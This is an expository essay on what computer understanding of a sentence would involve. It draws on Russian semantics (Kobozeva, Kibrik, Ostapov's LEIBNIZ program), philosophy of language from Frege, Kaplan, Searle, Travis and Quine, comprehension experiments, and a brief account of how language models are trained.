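# What It Would Mean for a Computer to Understand a Sentence

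## What does it mean to ask whether a computer understands a sentence?

Natural language understanding is the branch of computer science concerned with getting machines to work out what people convey in ordinary languages such as English or Russian. Programmers have worked on it since the 1960s, at first by writing rules and dictionaries by hand. Most current systems use language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text by training on very large collections of it. Linguists, philosophers and engineers disagree about whether such systems understand the sentences they process, partly because they use the same words to ask different questions.

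The words "sentence" and "understand" are both ambiguous in this question. "Sentence" can mean a piece of language or something a person said at a certain moment, and there is more to understand in what a person said. "Understand" can mean following what somebody said or grasping a subject such as medicine.

### Sentences, utterances and two kinds of content

*Linguistic Semantics*, a Russian university textbook by Irina Kobozeva (2000), uses the example "He swam a hundred metres crawl in 45 seconds", borrowed from the linguist Yuri Apresyan. Anyone who knows the language can tell from the words, grammar and intonation that some male person covered a hundred metres, used the crawl and took 45 seconds. When somebody actually says the sentence, a listener can also learn things that the words don't state. One who knows the record tables learns of a sensational world record. If the speaker is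 discussing candidates for a team, a swimmer with slower times may gather that he has lost his place.

Linguists distinguish a sentence from an utterance. A sentence is a string of words belonging to a language, considered apart from any occasion of use. An utterance is a sentence as someone uses it, to someone, on a particular occasion. Linguists draw a matching distinction between meaning and sense. The *meaning* of an expression is the information that the conventions of the language attach to it, whoever uses it. Its *sense* is what it conveys on an occasion. Kobozeva defines sense relative to a person and a time, so an expression has a sense for somebody while that person is producing it or taking it in. An expression therefore has one meaning for all speakers of a language but may have a different sense for each listener.

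Kobozeva bases these definitions on how Russians use two everyday words, *znachenie* (roughly "meaning") and *smysl* (roughly "sense"). People establish a *znachenie* and then know it, as they know a dictionary entry, but they have to look for, catch or guess a *smysl*. A chance meeting in the street can have a *smysl*, whereas a *znachenie* requires some system of signs. When Pushkin's heroine Tatyana looks for the *znachenie* of her dream, she is treating the dream as a text that a dream-book could decode. English separates the two ideas less clearly, since people ask "what did you mean?" when they want to know the sense. The logician Gottlob Frege gave the German counterparts of the two words his own technical use, which is narrower than Kobozeva's.

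On a narrow view, semantics covers only conventional meaning. Kobozeva shows what this leaves out with a classroom example. The teacher asks where Vasya Ivanov is, and the pupils reply that he is ill. By convention, the answer to a "where" question is a place, yet nobody finds anything wrong with the reply. The narrow view has similar trouble with fragments, such as a traveller's "When's the one for Chita due?" These cases could be left to pragmatics, a neighbouring discipline, but that would require separating knowledge of language from knowledge of everything else, which Kobozeva doubts anyone can do in practice. She adds that computing helped to settle the matter, because conventional meaning alone proved insufficient once researchers wanted people to converse with computers in something close to ordinary language and wanted programs to draw conclusions from texts. She therefore adopts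 the principle of her teacher, the Moscow linguist Aleksandr Kibrik, that semantics covers whatever a speaker has in mind in making an utterance and a hearer must recover to interpret it correctly.

### One proposition, three aspects

The textbook's account of what there is to recover from a sentence starts with a series of short Russian examples, including "Petya is leaving", "Is Petya leaving?" and "Leave, Petya". All of them name Petya and connect him with a departure, but they differ in how the speaker relates to that departure. A speaker who says the first believes that Petya is leaving and wants the hearer to know, while a speaker who asks the second doesn't know whether he is leaving and wants the hearer to say.

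The common part is the *proposition*, the content that a statement shares with the matching question and that can be true or false. Logicians developed this notion in stages. At first they had only the judgement, a thought that affirms or denies something. Later they separated the content from the act of affirming it, so that "snakes have legs" became something a person could assert (falsely) or merely consider. Finally they noticed that questions, orders and wishes have such content too. Nearly every sentence does, apart from exclamations like "Ow!"

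"Petya is leaving" has no truth value until one knows which Petya the speaker means and when the speaker is talking. It may be true if said before Petya leaves, but it is false if said afterwards. Strictly, the sentence supplies only a formula with blanks, such as *leave(x, t)*, which logicians call a propositional function. The context in which it is said determines the person *x* and the time *t*, so a person or computer given only the sentence cannot determine even its plainest factual content.

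Around the proposition Kobozeva distinguishes three components of what an utterance conveys, here under the names that later passed into computing.

The **cognitive**, or propositional, aspect consists of the facts an utterance describes and what follows from them. In the example, the fact is that Petya left, and one consequence is that he is no longer here.

The **communicative** aspect is how the content is arranged so that some parts stand out and others form the background. "Ivan sold Petr the skis for ten roubles" and "Petr bought the skis from Ivan for ten roubles" are true in the same circumstances, but the first emphasizes Ivan's role and the second Petr's. The linguist Wallace Chafe proposed calling this "packaging."

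The **pragmatic**, or illocutionary, aspect is what the speaker does by producing the utterance, and for what purpose. A speaker might say "A constable came up to Gradusov" to report something, describe a scene or warn somebody. This aspect also includes information about the speaker's own state and attitudes.

Kobozeva warns that the label "communicative" can mislead. One school of Russian linguists speaks of the "communicative organisation" of sense, meaning only how the sense is packaged. A newcomer will naturally think of the speaker's communicative intention, which belongs to the pragmatic aspect, not the communicative one.

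A listener can understand one aspect of a sentence and miss another. A foreigner who takes "Is Petya leaving?" for a statement understands the proposition but misses that the speaker is asking whether it is true. Someone who hears "It's Petya who's leaving" and takes away only that Petya is leaving misses the contrast with other people who might have left. In cases like these, a plain yes or no is a poor answer to "did he understand?", and there is no reason to expect the question to be simpler when the listener is a machine.

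### From eight components to three

Kibrik (1982) gave a longer list in *Components of Semantic Representation*, arguing that the meaning of a text is not uniform and naming eight components of it. He mentioned artificial intelligence, question answering and human-machine communication among the fields that could use such a list.

| Component | What it does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Situational | gives the main content, a situation outside the message | the bare event of Petya's departure |
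| Referential | ties units of the text to ideas about units of reality | articles, number, "this" and "that" |
| Modal | gives the speaker's degree of certainty that the situation is real | moods, modal verbs, "probably" |
| Deictic | ties the content to the coordinates of the act of speaking | person, tense, polite forms |
| Packaging | fits the utterance into the surrounding discourse | old and new information, contrast |
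| Logical | ties the text to the speaker's knowledge of the world | what the speaker presupposes and what he asserts |
| Emotive | ties the content to the speaker's wishes and condition | usually tone of voice |
| Illocutionary | ties the utterance to the speaker's intentions | informing the hearer, influencing his actions |

Kibrik did not think that one could identify these components one at a time from the surface of a text. He observed that languages fuse them, and he thought this explained why linguists had discovered some of them so late. In "Leave, Petya", for example, a single verb form expresses both the event and the fact that the speaker is telling Petya to bring it about. Kibrik also rejected the opposition between semantics and pragmatics, because he believed that a representation of an utterance has to include all the information needed to interpret it properly.

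Kobozeva's scheme keeps three of the eight almost unchanged: the situational component (as the proposition), packaging and the illocutionary component. She treats reference and time as part of the proposition, and the speaker's emotional state as part of the pragmatic component. Modality is harder to place, because she counts the "must" of duty as part of the proposition but explains the "must" of "by my reckoning she must be due to give birth" through what the speaker knows. Presupposition, the content that an utterance takes for granted, appears both as a logical relation between sentences and, under packaging, as what the speaker supposes the hearer to know already. The three-way division is therefore a convenient grouping without sharp borders.

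In *Logical analysis of natural language semantics* (2013), Yuriy Ostapov of the Institute of Cybernetics in Kyiv applies the division to computing. He asks what computer understanding means, how to implement it, and how to check it. He defines it as algorithms that represent the semantics of sentences and check the representation. To implement it, a program turns each sentence into predicates, which are formulas that record actions, objects, times and places. To check it, one asks the program simple questions, which test whether it has recorded who did what, and logical questions, which test whether it can draw inferences from the facts it holds.

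Ostapov takes the three aspects from Kobozeva but considers only the cognitive one, for a practical reason. The engineer who writes the program and the expert who tests it need something they can agree on. Ostapov thinks they can agree on the content of a declarative sentence, as long as they share assumptions about what exists and how people come to know it, use the same dictionary and follow the same grammar.

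Ostapov changes the cognitive aspect slightly. For Kobozeva, the proposition is what statements, questions and orders have in common. Ostapov considers only declarative sentences, and he adds the general assertions that follow from the facts. The addition is reasonable, since a program that had stored the sale of the skis but could not work out who owns them now would not be impressive. The restriction is a more serious change. The engineer and the expert could agree that the program had recorded the swimmer's time correctly, even though it had no record of why the speaker mentioned that time in a discussion of the team. This was a sensible place for an engineer to start, but a system that passes Ostapov's checks has shown understanding of only one of the three aspects.

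### Understanding a sentence and understanding a subject

Much recent writing on AI and understanding is about understanding a subject rather than a sentence. In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) imagine a doctor who consults a language model about a puzzling case and receives an unexpected diagnosis. How far she should trust the diagnosis depends on whether the model understands the disease, connecting its causes with its symptoms and treatments, or only repeats medical language. Philosophers call this objectual understanding, the kind people claim when they say "I understand X" and X is a subject matter or a body of information. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* quotes the philosopher Jonathan Kvanvig's examples of understanding the presidency, or politics.

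A person can have either kind of understanding without the other. A reader with no medical training can follow "Lupus can inflame the kidneys" and answer questions about what it states without knowing why this happens or what a doctor should do about it. A lupus specialist who knows no Hungarian understands the disease but not a Hungarian sentence about it.

The literatures are also separate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) concentrates on how people understand the natural world and one another, and discusses languages only occasionally. Philosophers of language have long argued over how meaning and understanding are related. *Meaning and understanding* (Rumfitt, 1998) describes two sides of this dispute. One influential school holds that questions about meaning simply are questions about understanding. Its opponents explain meaning first, for instance through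 truth or inference, and then explain understanding as the correct recovery of meaning. Kibrik's account of a hearer who recovers what the speaker had in mind is closer to the second view, though what his hearer recovers is broader than conventional meaning.

It matters which kind of understanding a claim about AI concerns. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) equates understanding a domain with having a mental model of its structure that makes prediction possible. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes three tiers of understanding, and a model reaches the highest when it stops relying on memorised facts and finds a compact procedure that connects them. A system could fall short of that standard in medicine and still follow every sentence in a patient's letter. But other papers focus on language. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025)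 examines how models represent the meanings of words and sentences. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), part of a debate among language scientists, argues that it is hard to maintain that the most advanced models do not understand language at all. That judgement doesn't establish that they understand language the way people do, or that they understand medicine.

Understanding a sentence deeply requires some knowledge of its subject, though usually far less than a specialist has. In *What does it mean to understand language?*, Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues (2025) distinguish shallow from deep understanding of sentences. Shallow understanding recognises the words, fits them together and yields an approximate meaning based on how people use language. Deep understanding builds a model of the situation. One of their examples is a sentence about a man moving wet glue from one piece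 of wood to another. A reader who wonders whether he scraped it off with a knife or pressed the two pieces together is drawing on knowledge of glue. Casto and colleagues name early language models such as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, as the clearest example of systems with only shallow understanding.

### How a language model works

A language model operates on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The program converts each token of the input into a list of numbers, its embedding, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer combines them by multiplication and some simple non-linear functions, then adds its results to a running store that later layers use. Finally, the program calculates, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. After "Petya is", the token "leaving" might get a fairly high probability and "Tuesday" a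 tiny one. To produce text, the program picks a token, adds it to the input and repeats the calculation. Queloz and Beckmann compare the running store to a table in a jury room, where each day's new panel of jurors finds the notes of earlier panels and leaves its own.

The weights, which are the multipliers inside the layers, start out random. To train them, developers run the network over a huge body of text. At each position, an algorithm adjusts the weights to lower the *surprisal* of the token that came next, which is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to that token. This is called self-supervision because the text itself contains the right answers, so nobody has to label anything. The result is a base model. Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, notes that researchers can tell from the surprisal of a sentence whether it is grammatical,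 yet base models appear unable to judge this when asked. Companies usually train a base model further, on examples of instructions and on feedback about its answers, to turn it into a chatbot. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, distinguishes the two because one may think that a chatbot trained on feedback has semantic understanding but that a base model does not.

This procedure does not separate facts from packaging or purposes. A wrong prediction changes the weights whatever the reason for the error. A network that gives "He's ill" a high probability after "Where is Vasya Ivanov?" has learned something about how people answer that question, but its surprisal would be equally low whether it had learned what teachers want to know or which words tend to follow which. Ostapov could look up the entry for a given fact in his database, but a language model has only weights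 and the numbers they produce, so researchers have to find out by experiment which aspects of an utterance those numbers capture.

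## How does the sense of a sentence depend on its reader?

Ostapov uses "Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo" to show how readers might understand even a seemingly clear sentence differently. Most readers take Napoleon to be the French emperor, but somebody could have given that name to a horse, and a reader who believes in the migration of souls might take it to mean a soul that has lived in several bodies. Each interpretation gives the sentence a different sense. Ostapov therefore separates the sense a sentence has for its author from the sense it has for a reader. The two can differ because author and reader know different amounts and hold different views about what exists and how people find things out.

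The remedy depends on what the reader is missing. Someone who has never heard of Waterloo lacks knowledge, which an encyclopedia would supply. Someone who thinks of the horse may know the history but have missed the conversation's move from the stables to the emperor, so that reader lacks context. The believer in migrating souls may know the history and have followed the whole conversation, but has a different *ontology*, a set of assumptions about what kinds of things exist and how they are related. Learning more about the battle would not remove that difference.

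### What the reader knows

Readers may differ over the sense of a proper name, and a dictionary rarely helps. In *On Sense and Reference* (1892), Frege distinguished a name's reference, which is the person or thing it stands for, from its sense, which is the way the name presents that person or thing. This is a narrower use of "sense" than Kobozeva's. In a footnote, Frege observed that one speaker might take the sense of "Aristotle" to be "the pupil of Plato and teacher of Alexander the Great", while another might take it to be "the teacher of Alexander the Great who was born in Stagira". The first speaker would then learn something new from "Aristotle was born in Stagira", but the second already includes the birthplace in the name's sense. Frege tolerated such differences in ordinary language as long as both speakers referred to the same man, but he wanted to keep them out of a demonstrative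 science.

Frege (1918), in *Der Gedanke* ("The Thought"), imagines two men who use the sentence "Dr Gustav Lauben has been wounded". Leo Peter knows Lauben as the only doctor living at a certain address. Herbert Garner knows only when and where Lauben was born. Frege says that, as far as this name goes, the two men do not speak the same language. They attach different thoughts to the sentence, where a "thought" is the kind of sense that can be true or false. Frege then has Peter use the name "Dr Lauben" and Garner use "Gustav Lauben". Garner might believe that Dr Lauben has been wounded but, misled by false reports, believe that Gustav Lauben has not. Since he can accept one thought and reject the other, they must be different, even though both are about the same man and are always true or false together.

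Many of Frege's readers have found this alarming. If each speaker has his own Fregean sense for a name, it is hard to see how such senses differ from private mental images, or how people communicate. Michaelson and Textor, in *Tolerating Sense Variation*, defend Frege by looking at what the speakers are doing together. If Peter and Garner only have to send medics to the right man, it is enough that they refer to the same man. A jury deciding whether Lauben is guilty needs more than a shared referent. Suppose one juror, Franz, thinks of Lauben as the man born in Dresden on a certain date, while another, Otto, thinks of him as the tenant of a ground-floor flat in Jena. If evidence shows that the culprit came from Dresden, Franz will see that it bears on the case, but Otto won't.

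The jurors could fix this by telling each other what they know about Lauben, and real jurors presumably do. But they would first have to notice the difference, and they can't detect it from the sentence "Lauben is guilty" alone. So how much a speaker and a hearer must share seems to depend on what they need the sentence for.

Readers often use what they know to decide which meaning of an ordinary word is intended. Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, gives the classic example, from the early days of machine translation. A little boy called John is looking for his toy box and at last finds it: "The box was in the pen." A pen may be a writing instrument or an enclosure for small children. Anybody with enough English picks the enclosure at once, but Bar-Hillel claimed that no existing or imaginable program could do so. The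 reader knows roughly how big toy boxes, playpens and writing pens are, and no dictionary or program of the time gave a computer that knowledge.

Bar-Hillel argued against the mathematician Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had set off much of the research. Weaver had suggested that the meaning of an ambiguous word could be settled by looking at enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for an intelligent reader. A program that relied on neighbouring words would correctly take "pen" to mean a writing instrument in "The pen was in the inkstand", but would wrongly do the same in "The inkstand was in the pen". He dismissed the idea of giving the machine a "universal encyclopedia", arguing that people know infinitely many facts. Someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine and so on, and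 plainly has not memorised each of these facts.

This forecast was wrong. Current language models usually translate such sentences correctly, and nobody had to write the encyclopedia by hand. Bar-Hillel's account of what the reader contributes has held up much better. Saba (2006), in *Language, logic and ontology*, gives a similar example with a pronoun. After "John shot a policeman", readers take "He immediately fled" to be about John and "He immediately fell down" to be about the policeman, because they know what usually happens to people who shoot and people who are shot. They may have to reconsider if they learn that John is seven years old and was firing a bazooka.

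Readers who know the same facts can still interpret a sentence differently. "John defended a jailed activist in every country" can mean that John defended the same activist in every country or a different one in each. Saba mentions experiments by Kurtzman and MacDonald (1993) which suggest that people differ in which reading of such sentences they prefer, even in the same linguistic context.

In *Contextual Prerequisites for Understanding* (1972), the psychologists John Bransford and Marcia Johnson tested what happens when people cannot connect a whole passage with anything they know. They wrote a paragraph about balloons, closed windows, an electric wire and a string that might break. Every sentence in it is ordinary English, yet it is very hard to say what is going on. A picture shows that a man with a guitar is serenading a woman at a high window, through a loudspeaker that balloons hold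 up beside her. Some participants saw this picture before hearing the passage and some saw it afterwards. Others saw the same objects in a different arrangement. Two groups had no picture, and one of these heard the passage twice. Everyone then wrote down what they remembered, and the researchers counted how many of the passage's 14 ideas each person recalled. Nail IB's revision guide, *The Power of Context in Text Comprehension Bransford & Johnson's Study*, lists the average scores.

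| What participants had | Ideas recalled |
|---|---|
| No picture, passage heard once | 3.6 |
| No picture, passage heard twice | 3.8 |
| Full picture before the passage | 8.0 |
| Full picture after the passage | 3.6 |
| Same objects, differently arranged | 4.0 |

A second hearing made almost no difference. Seeing the picture afterwards made almost none either, so the picture was not simply reminding people of what they had already taken in. The rearranged picture helped very little, which suggests that listeners needed to know how the objects were related, not just what they were.

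Another passage described washing clothes in such general terms that few people could guess the topic. According to InThinking, a teaching site, two judges scored each participant's summary against a list of 18 ideas. People who were told the topic beforehand recalled 5.8 ideas on average, compared with 2.8 for those who were never told and 2.7 for those told only afterwards. The participants presumably all knew how to do laundry. Bransford and Johnson concluded that "prior knowledge of a situation does not guarantee its usefulness for comprehension", because a reader has to apply that knowledge while taking in the text.

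The participants' ratings of how well they had understood the passages followed the same pattern as their recall, which suggests that knowing the topic helped them understand the passages as well as remember them. But the researchers wrote these passages to be obscure, so the size of the effect is a poor guide to how much a reader gains from knowing the topic of ordinary text such as a newspaper report, which usually has a headline and names its subject in the first line.

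A reader can miss the intended topic of a passage and still find a coherent meaning in it. In *Frameworks for Comprehending Discourse* (1977), Richard Anderson and colleagues gave two ambiguous passages to students of physical education and of music. One passage could describe either a prisoner planning an escape or a wrestler in trouble, and the other could describe an evening of cards or a musical rehearsal. The physical education students tended to read the passages as being about wrestling and cards, while the music students tended to read them as being about the prisoner and the rehearsal. Both readings were coherent, so a reader could not have discovered a mistake by checking whether the story made sense.

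### When and where someone says it

A reader cannot work out who "I" refers to from knowledge alone. In *Der Gedanke*, Frege points out that the words of a sentence alone, as a phonograph might preserve them, often do not express a complete thought. The time of speaking can be part of what expresses the thought, as with "Petya is leaving". Someone who said something yesterday using the word "today" has to replace it with "yesterday" to say the same thing now. Pointing and glances can also be part of what expresses a thought.

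The word "I" gave Frege particular trouble. He believed that each person is presented to himself in a way that he is presented to no one else. If Dr Lauben thinks of himself in this way when he thinks about his wound, only he can grasp the thought. To tell others, he must use "I" in a sense they can also grasp, perhaps "he who is speaking to you at this moment". A thought that only one person can grasp is hard to reconcile with Frege's view that thoughts are public. Skiba argues in *Frege’s Unthinkable Thoughts* that every thought can be public even if some of the senses that speakers attach to words are private.

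David Kaplan proposed a tidier treatment in *Demonstratives*, which circulated from 1977 and was published in 1989. He distinguished two things a reader may know about a sentence. Its *character* is a rule that takes a context (a speaker, a time and a place) and returns a content. Its *content* is what the speaker says in that context, which is true or false depending on how the world is. If *K* is the character, *c* a context and *w* a way the world might be, then *K(c)* is the content and *K(c)(w)* is its truth value. When Anna and Boris each say "I am hungry", their sentences have the same character but different contents. If Boris instead tells Anna "You are hungry", his sentence has the same content as hers, though its character is different. In the terms used so far, character belongs to meaning, and content is the proposition.

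The distinction explains some odd facts. "I am here now" is true whenever somebody says it, yet what the speaker says is not a necessary truth, since he could have been somewhere else. Kaplan also imagines seeing the reflection of a man whose trousers seem to be on fire. If the man is Kaplan himself, "His trousers are on fire" and "My trousers are on fire" have the same content, but only the second thought will make him reach for water. A hearer who recovers the right content may therefore still miss something important.

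In Kaplan's scheme, readers interpret words like "I", "here" and "now" by following conventions that specify what to look for in the context. John Searle argued that readers also depend on context where no convention directs them to it. His best-known example, from *The Background of Meaning* (1980), is the verb "cut". Searle says it has the same literal meaning in "cut the grass" and "cut the cake", yet stabbing the lawn with a knife does not carry out the first order, and running a lawnmower over the cake does not carry out the second. Defining "cut grass" as "mow grass" in the dictionary would not solve the problem, because on a farm that sells turf, an order to cut some grass may well mean slicing it into strips, much as one slices a cake.

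To understand a sentence, a hearer relies on what Searle called the *Background*. It consists of abilities, habits and know-how rather than a list of beliefs. Searle doubted that anyone could write it all down, because understanding each sentence that described it would also depend on some Background.

Charles Travis took the point further in *Pragmatics* (1997) with the example of Pia, who paints the russet leaves of her Japanese maple green because she thinks leaves ought to be green. "The leaves are green now," she says, and this seems true. Then a botanist phones, looking for green leaves for a study of their chemistry. Pia tells him that the leaves on her tree are green and he can have them. This time, what she says seems false. The leaves haven't changed between the two remarks, and "green" does not appear to be ambiguous in the way that "pen" is.

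Contextualists draw a general lesson from such cases. The strongest version of their view is that the conventional meaning of a sentence never fixes a proposition by itself, even after the reader has filled in every "I" and "now". In *Insensitive Semantics* (2005), Herman Cappelen and Ernie Lepore reply by defending *minimalism*, the view that only a short list of words, close to Kaplan's, changes content with the context. Once it is settled which leaves Pia means and when she is speaking, "The leaves are green" expresses the same small proposition to everybody, that the leaves are green. Speakers also convey many other things, which vary without limit, but the small proposition is always among them. Cappelen and Lepore argue that if content shifted with every change of context, it would be a miracle that people in different situations ever understood one another.

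One of their tests is based on how people report what others have said. If Anna and Boris each say "I am hungry", a listener cannot report this by saying, "They both said that I am hungry." But a neighbour who overheard both of Pia's remarks could say, "She told them both that the leaves were green." This suggests that "green" does not work like "I", which favours the minimalists. The evidence is not decisive, because people report one another loosely and often use a single word for somewhat different claims.

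Pia's leaves are harder for minimalists to explain when one asks whether the small proposition is true. If it is true, Pia told the botanist the truth and merely misled him. If it is false, her first remark was also false, even though the tree she was looking at was covered in green paint. Cappelen and Lepore say that it is not the job of semantics to decide what being green consists in. Their position is consistent but doesn't help the botanist much, because he could grasp the small proposition perfectly and still not know whether the trip was worth making.

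Contextualists have to explain how hearers arrive at the right content so quickly, and appealing to context is only the start of an explanation. Their best reply to the charge that their view makes communication a miracle is that people share a great deal of Background and seldom need to understand a sentence in exactly the same way. Both camps accept that Pia's hearers need more than the conventional meaning of her words. They disagree about whether the extra material belongs to what her sentence says or to what she conveys by uttering it, but we can judge whether the botanist understood her without settling that. A computer could pass one of Ostapov's simple questions by answering "green" when asked what colour the leaves are, and might still send the botanist painted leaves.

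### What the reader takes to exist

Even a hearer who knows the facts and has followed the conversation has to divide the world into things that the words can stand for. W. V. Quine asked how anyone could tell whether two people divide it in the same way. In *Word and Object* (1960), he imagines a linguist studying a language that nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past, a local says "Gavagai," and the linguist writes down "rabbit." But the word might instead apply to undetached parts of a rabbit or to a brief stage in a rabbit's life, since both are present whenever a rabbit is. Pointing does not help, because pointing at a rabbit also means pointing at part of one.

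The linguist might point to the rabbit's ear and then its foot, and ask whether this is the same *gavagai* as that, but to ask this he needs the local expression for "is the same as". If he translates that expression as "belongs with", a "yes" fits "rabbit part" as well as "rabbit". Quine concluded that rival translation manuals could each fit everything the speakers say and do, and that no further fact would make one of them right. In *Ontological Relativity* (1969) he inferred that we can say what a person's words refer to only relative to a chosen way of translating them. He thought this was as true of neighbours who both speak English as of the linguist and the local.

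One of the main replies, Gareth Evans's *Identity and Predication* (1975), looks at how words combine. Suppose the speakers accept "white gavagai" when they see a white rabbit but reject it for a brown rabbit with a white foot. If *gavagai* applied to rabbit parts, the foot would be a white *gavagai*, and they should accept the phrase in both cases. A translator who insists on rabbit parts can take the word for "white" to mean "part of a white animal", but he will have to reinterpret many other words in similar ways, and he will have no explanation of why people combine words as they do. A follower of Quine can answer that the simpler translation manual is only more convenient. The dispute is then about whether a good explanation of how people speak is evidence about what their words refer to, as a good explanation in physics is evidence about particles. Evans seems to have the stronger case,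 unless there is some reason to hold claims about meaning to a stricter standard than other claims.

Even if Quine is right, the consequences for everyday understanding are limited. A visitor could use any of his rival translation manuals to predict when the speakers would say "Gavagai" and when they would deny it, and so would look up at the right moment.

Believing that souls can migrate to new bodies makes a more practical difference. Two readers may agree that "Napoleon" stands for the emperor and that he died in 1821, but only the reader without this belief will infer that nobody alive today lost the Battle of Waterloo. The other thinks that Napoleon may be living down the road under another name. They draw different consequences from the same sentence, and a sentence's consequences belong to its cognitive aspect.

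Saba is more hopeful that speakers share an ontology. He argues that one can discover it by asking which descriptions make sense of which things. For example, it makes sense to call an elephant smart but not a table, and to call an event imminent but not an elephant. He applied the test by hand to about a thousand nouns and a thousand adjectives and verbs, and assumed that a five-year-old could answer such questions. Some tables have since been sold as "smart", but Saba would presumably call that a new sense of the word. His view is plausible for elephants and tables, but it does not settle the argument about souls, because "Napoleon remembers his earlier lives" makes sense to both readers, who disagree about whether it could be true.

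### What "understood correctly" can mean

Ostapov hoped that his engineer and his expert, who share an ontology, a dictionary and a grammar, could still agree on an "objective component" of sense. He proposed an empiricist ontology, taken from Bertrand Russell, in which the world consists of physical objects that act or change at definite places and times, and a sentence about them is true if it conforms to the facts.

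The examples above show that this leaves much unsettled. Ostapov's ontology rules out the migrated soul but not the horse, which is as physical as the emperor. His dictionary lists both meanings of "pen", and his grammar allows for one jailed activist or several. Even a word with an agreed definition can be used in different senses. In an example from Kobozeva, people arguing about the "independence" of a branch office used the word in opposite senses because they had different sets of rights in mind. Ostapov makes an exception for words such as "good", "beauty" and "love", which he says have no standard meaning, and he admits that it is unclear how a computer could come to understand them.

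He says that one has to read a sentence together with its neighbours and with knowledge of the subject, but in practice the engineer and the expert bring much more, such as knowing how big a toy box is and what people generally do to cakes. They can certify only that two people with similar backgrounds agree. That agreement is useful, but both of them may be wrong about the author, who was perhaps writing about a horse.

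Frege wanted a firmer kind of objectivity, and argued that thoughts exist independently of anyone who thinks them. If the Pythagorean theorem were something in each person's mind, there would be my theorem and your theorem, and we could never contradict each other. We would be like two men quarrelling over whether a hundred-mark note is genuine, each meaning the one in his own pocket. The comparison shows that people who disagree must have something in common, but not that it must be a whole Fregean thought. If Peter says that Lauben has been wounded and Garner says that he hasn't, one of them is wrong, even though on Frege's own account they attach different senses to the name.

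A hearer, then, does not have to recover everything in the speaker's head. Kibrik's standard is that he must recover what the speaker had in mind, but this leaves out matters the speaker never considered. Somebody who asks for the cake to be cut has not considered lawnmowers, and Pia may not have thought about the paint when the botanist rang. The standard can be repaired by asking what the speaker would accept if the matter came up. The owner of the cake would certainly object to the lawnmower. Pia, once reminded of what the botanist wanted the leaves for, would probably take back her offer. In some cases the speaker would have no answer either, and then there is nothing more for the hearer to understand.

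On this view, a hearer understands an utterance correctly if he takes it in a way the speaker would accept for their shared purpose. A hearer who thinks Napoleon is a horse would misunderstand almost any conversation about the emperor. Knowing Lauben by his address instead of his birthday is harmless when he needs a medic, but may matter in a jury room. Someone who believes that souls migrate between bodies can understand a history lesson about Waterloo perfectly well, and would have difficulty only if asked where Napoleon is now. A test of a reader, human or machine, therefore has to specify who was speaking, to whom, and what the hearer needed to do with the answer.

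## How can a program be given the facts a sentence states?

Ostapov's engineer and expert can check a program only if it can store the facts that a sentence states. A list of words isn't enough, because "The man shot the girl" and "The girl shot the man" contain the same words but name different shooters. Logicians therefore write a proposition as a *predicate*, which stands for a property or relation, followed by *arguments*, which stand for the things that have it. The order of the arguments in *shoot(man, girl)* records who shot whom.

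### What it takes to grasp a proposition

A program can store *shoot(man, girl)* as easily as *blip(a, b)*, so storing a formula is not enough for understanding it. Many philosophers, following Frege and the early Wittgenstein, have held that to understand a statement is to know its *truth conditions*, meaning what the world would have to be like for it to be true. This does not require knowing whether the statement is true, so a detective can understand "The butler did it" before finding out whether he did. We can test whether a person understands a sentence by describing various situations and asking whether the sentence would be true in them.

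We can also check whether the person sees what follows from a sentence. One sentence *entails* another if the first cannot be true without the second also being true. "The man shot the girl" entails "Somebody shot the girl" but does not entail "The girl died". In Saba's example, John likes every famous actress. If Liz is a famous actress, then John likes Liz, however famous she is. If someone accepted both premises but was puzzled by the conclusion, we would doubt that he understood "every".

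We can't require a program to draw every consequence of a sentence to pass this check. The axioms of arithmetic entail theorems that took centuries to prove, and nobody concludes that earlier mathematicians failed to understand the axioms. We expect a reader to see the obvious consequences of a sentence, though we have no precise idea of which ones count as obvious.

In *Meaning and Necessity* (1947), the logician Rudolf Carnap distinguished the *extension* of an expression from its *intension*. The extension of "doctor" is the set of all doctors, and its intension is the property of being a doctor. The extension of a whole sentence is its truth value, and its intension is the proposition, which is much like what Kaplan called content. Ostapov applies Carnap's terms to the records in a database. The intension of a record describing a person is the properties it lists, and its extension is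 the real people who fit them. He says that when a sentence describes a real event, its extension is its truth value and its intension is the fact itself, which occupies certain regions of space and time.

That last step departs from Carnap and creates a problem for false sentences. "Napoleon won the battle of Waterloo" corresponds to no fact, so on this account it is unclear what its intension could be, yet people understand it. The program doesn't depend on this part of the theory, because it builds its records from the sentence whether or not the sentence is true.

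### Turning a sentence into records

*Object-oriented semantics of English in natural language understanding system* (Ostapov, 2011) describes the program LEIBNIZ. Ostapov wrote it in Visual Prolog, a programming language built around logical inference, and gave it a dictionary of about 2,400 words. It deals with people's social behaviour, and his examples are often about crime.

LEIBNIZ first parses a sentence to find its subject, verb, objects and adverbials, then fills in records of fixed types. Ostapov lists nineteen types, which he calls "typical predicates". They cover physical objects (persons, organisations, machines, animals), places and times, actions and messages, changes of state, and relations such as causes. Each type has a fixed set of fields, with sixteen for a person, including one for the nose. An action has nineteen, including the verb, the tense, who acted, on whom, when,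 where, with what and why. Each record also has a code that other records use to refer to it, so the records for a text form a network. Ostapov chose a small number of types because he thought that designing a separate structure for every word would lead to deadlock.

To fill in an action record, the program looks up the verb. This is the main content of the entry for "shoot", in the sense of killing somebody:

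| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Type of action | PROPEL (applying a force to an object) |
| Who acts | a person |
| On whom | a person |
| With what | a weapon |
| Scale affected | health |
| State before | +50 |
| State after | −100 |

The health scale runs from −100, which is death, to +100. The entry thus supplies what happened to the girl after the man shot her, which the sentence leaves out and any reader would want to know. But people can survive gunshots. Ostapov allows a verb several entries, so he could add one for shootings that only wound. The new entry would also require two people and a weapon, however, so these restrictions would give the program no way to choose between the two entries. A human reader who learns that the man shot her in the foot can choose easily, because they know that a foot wound usually isn't fatal.

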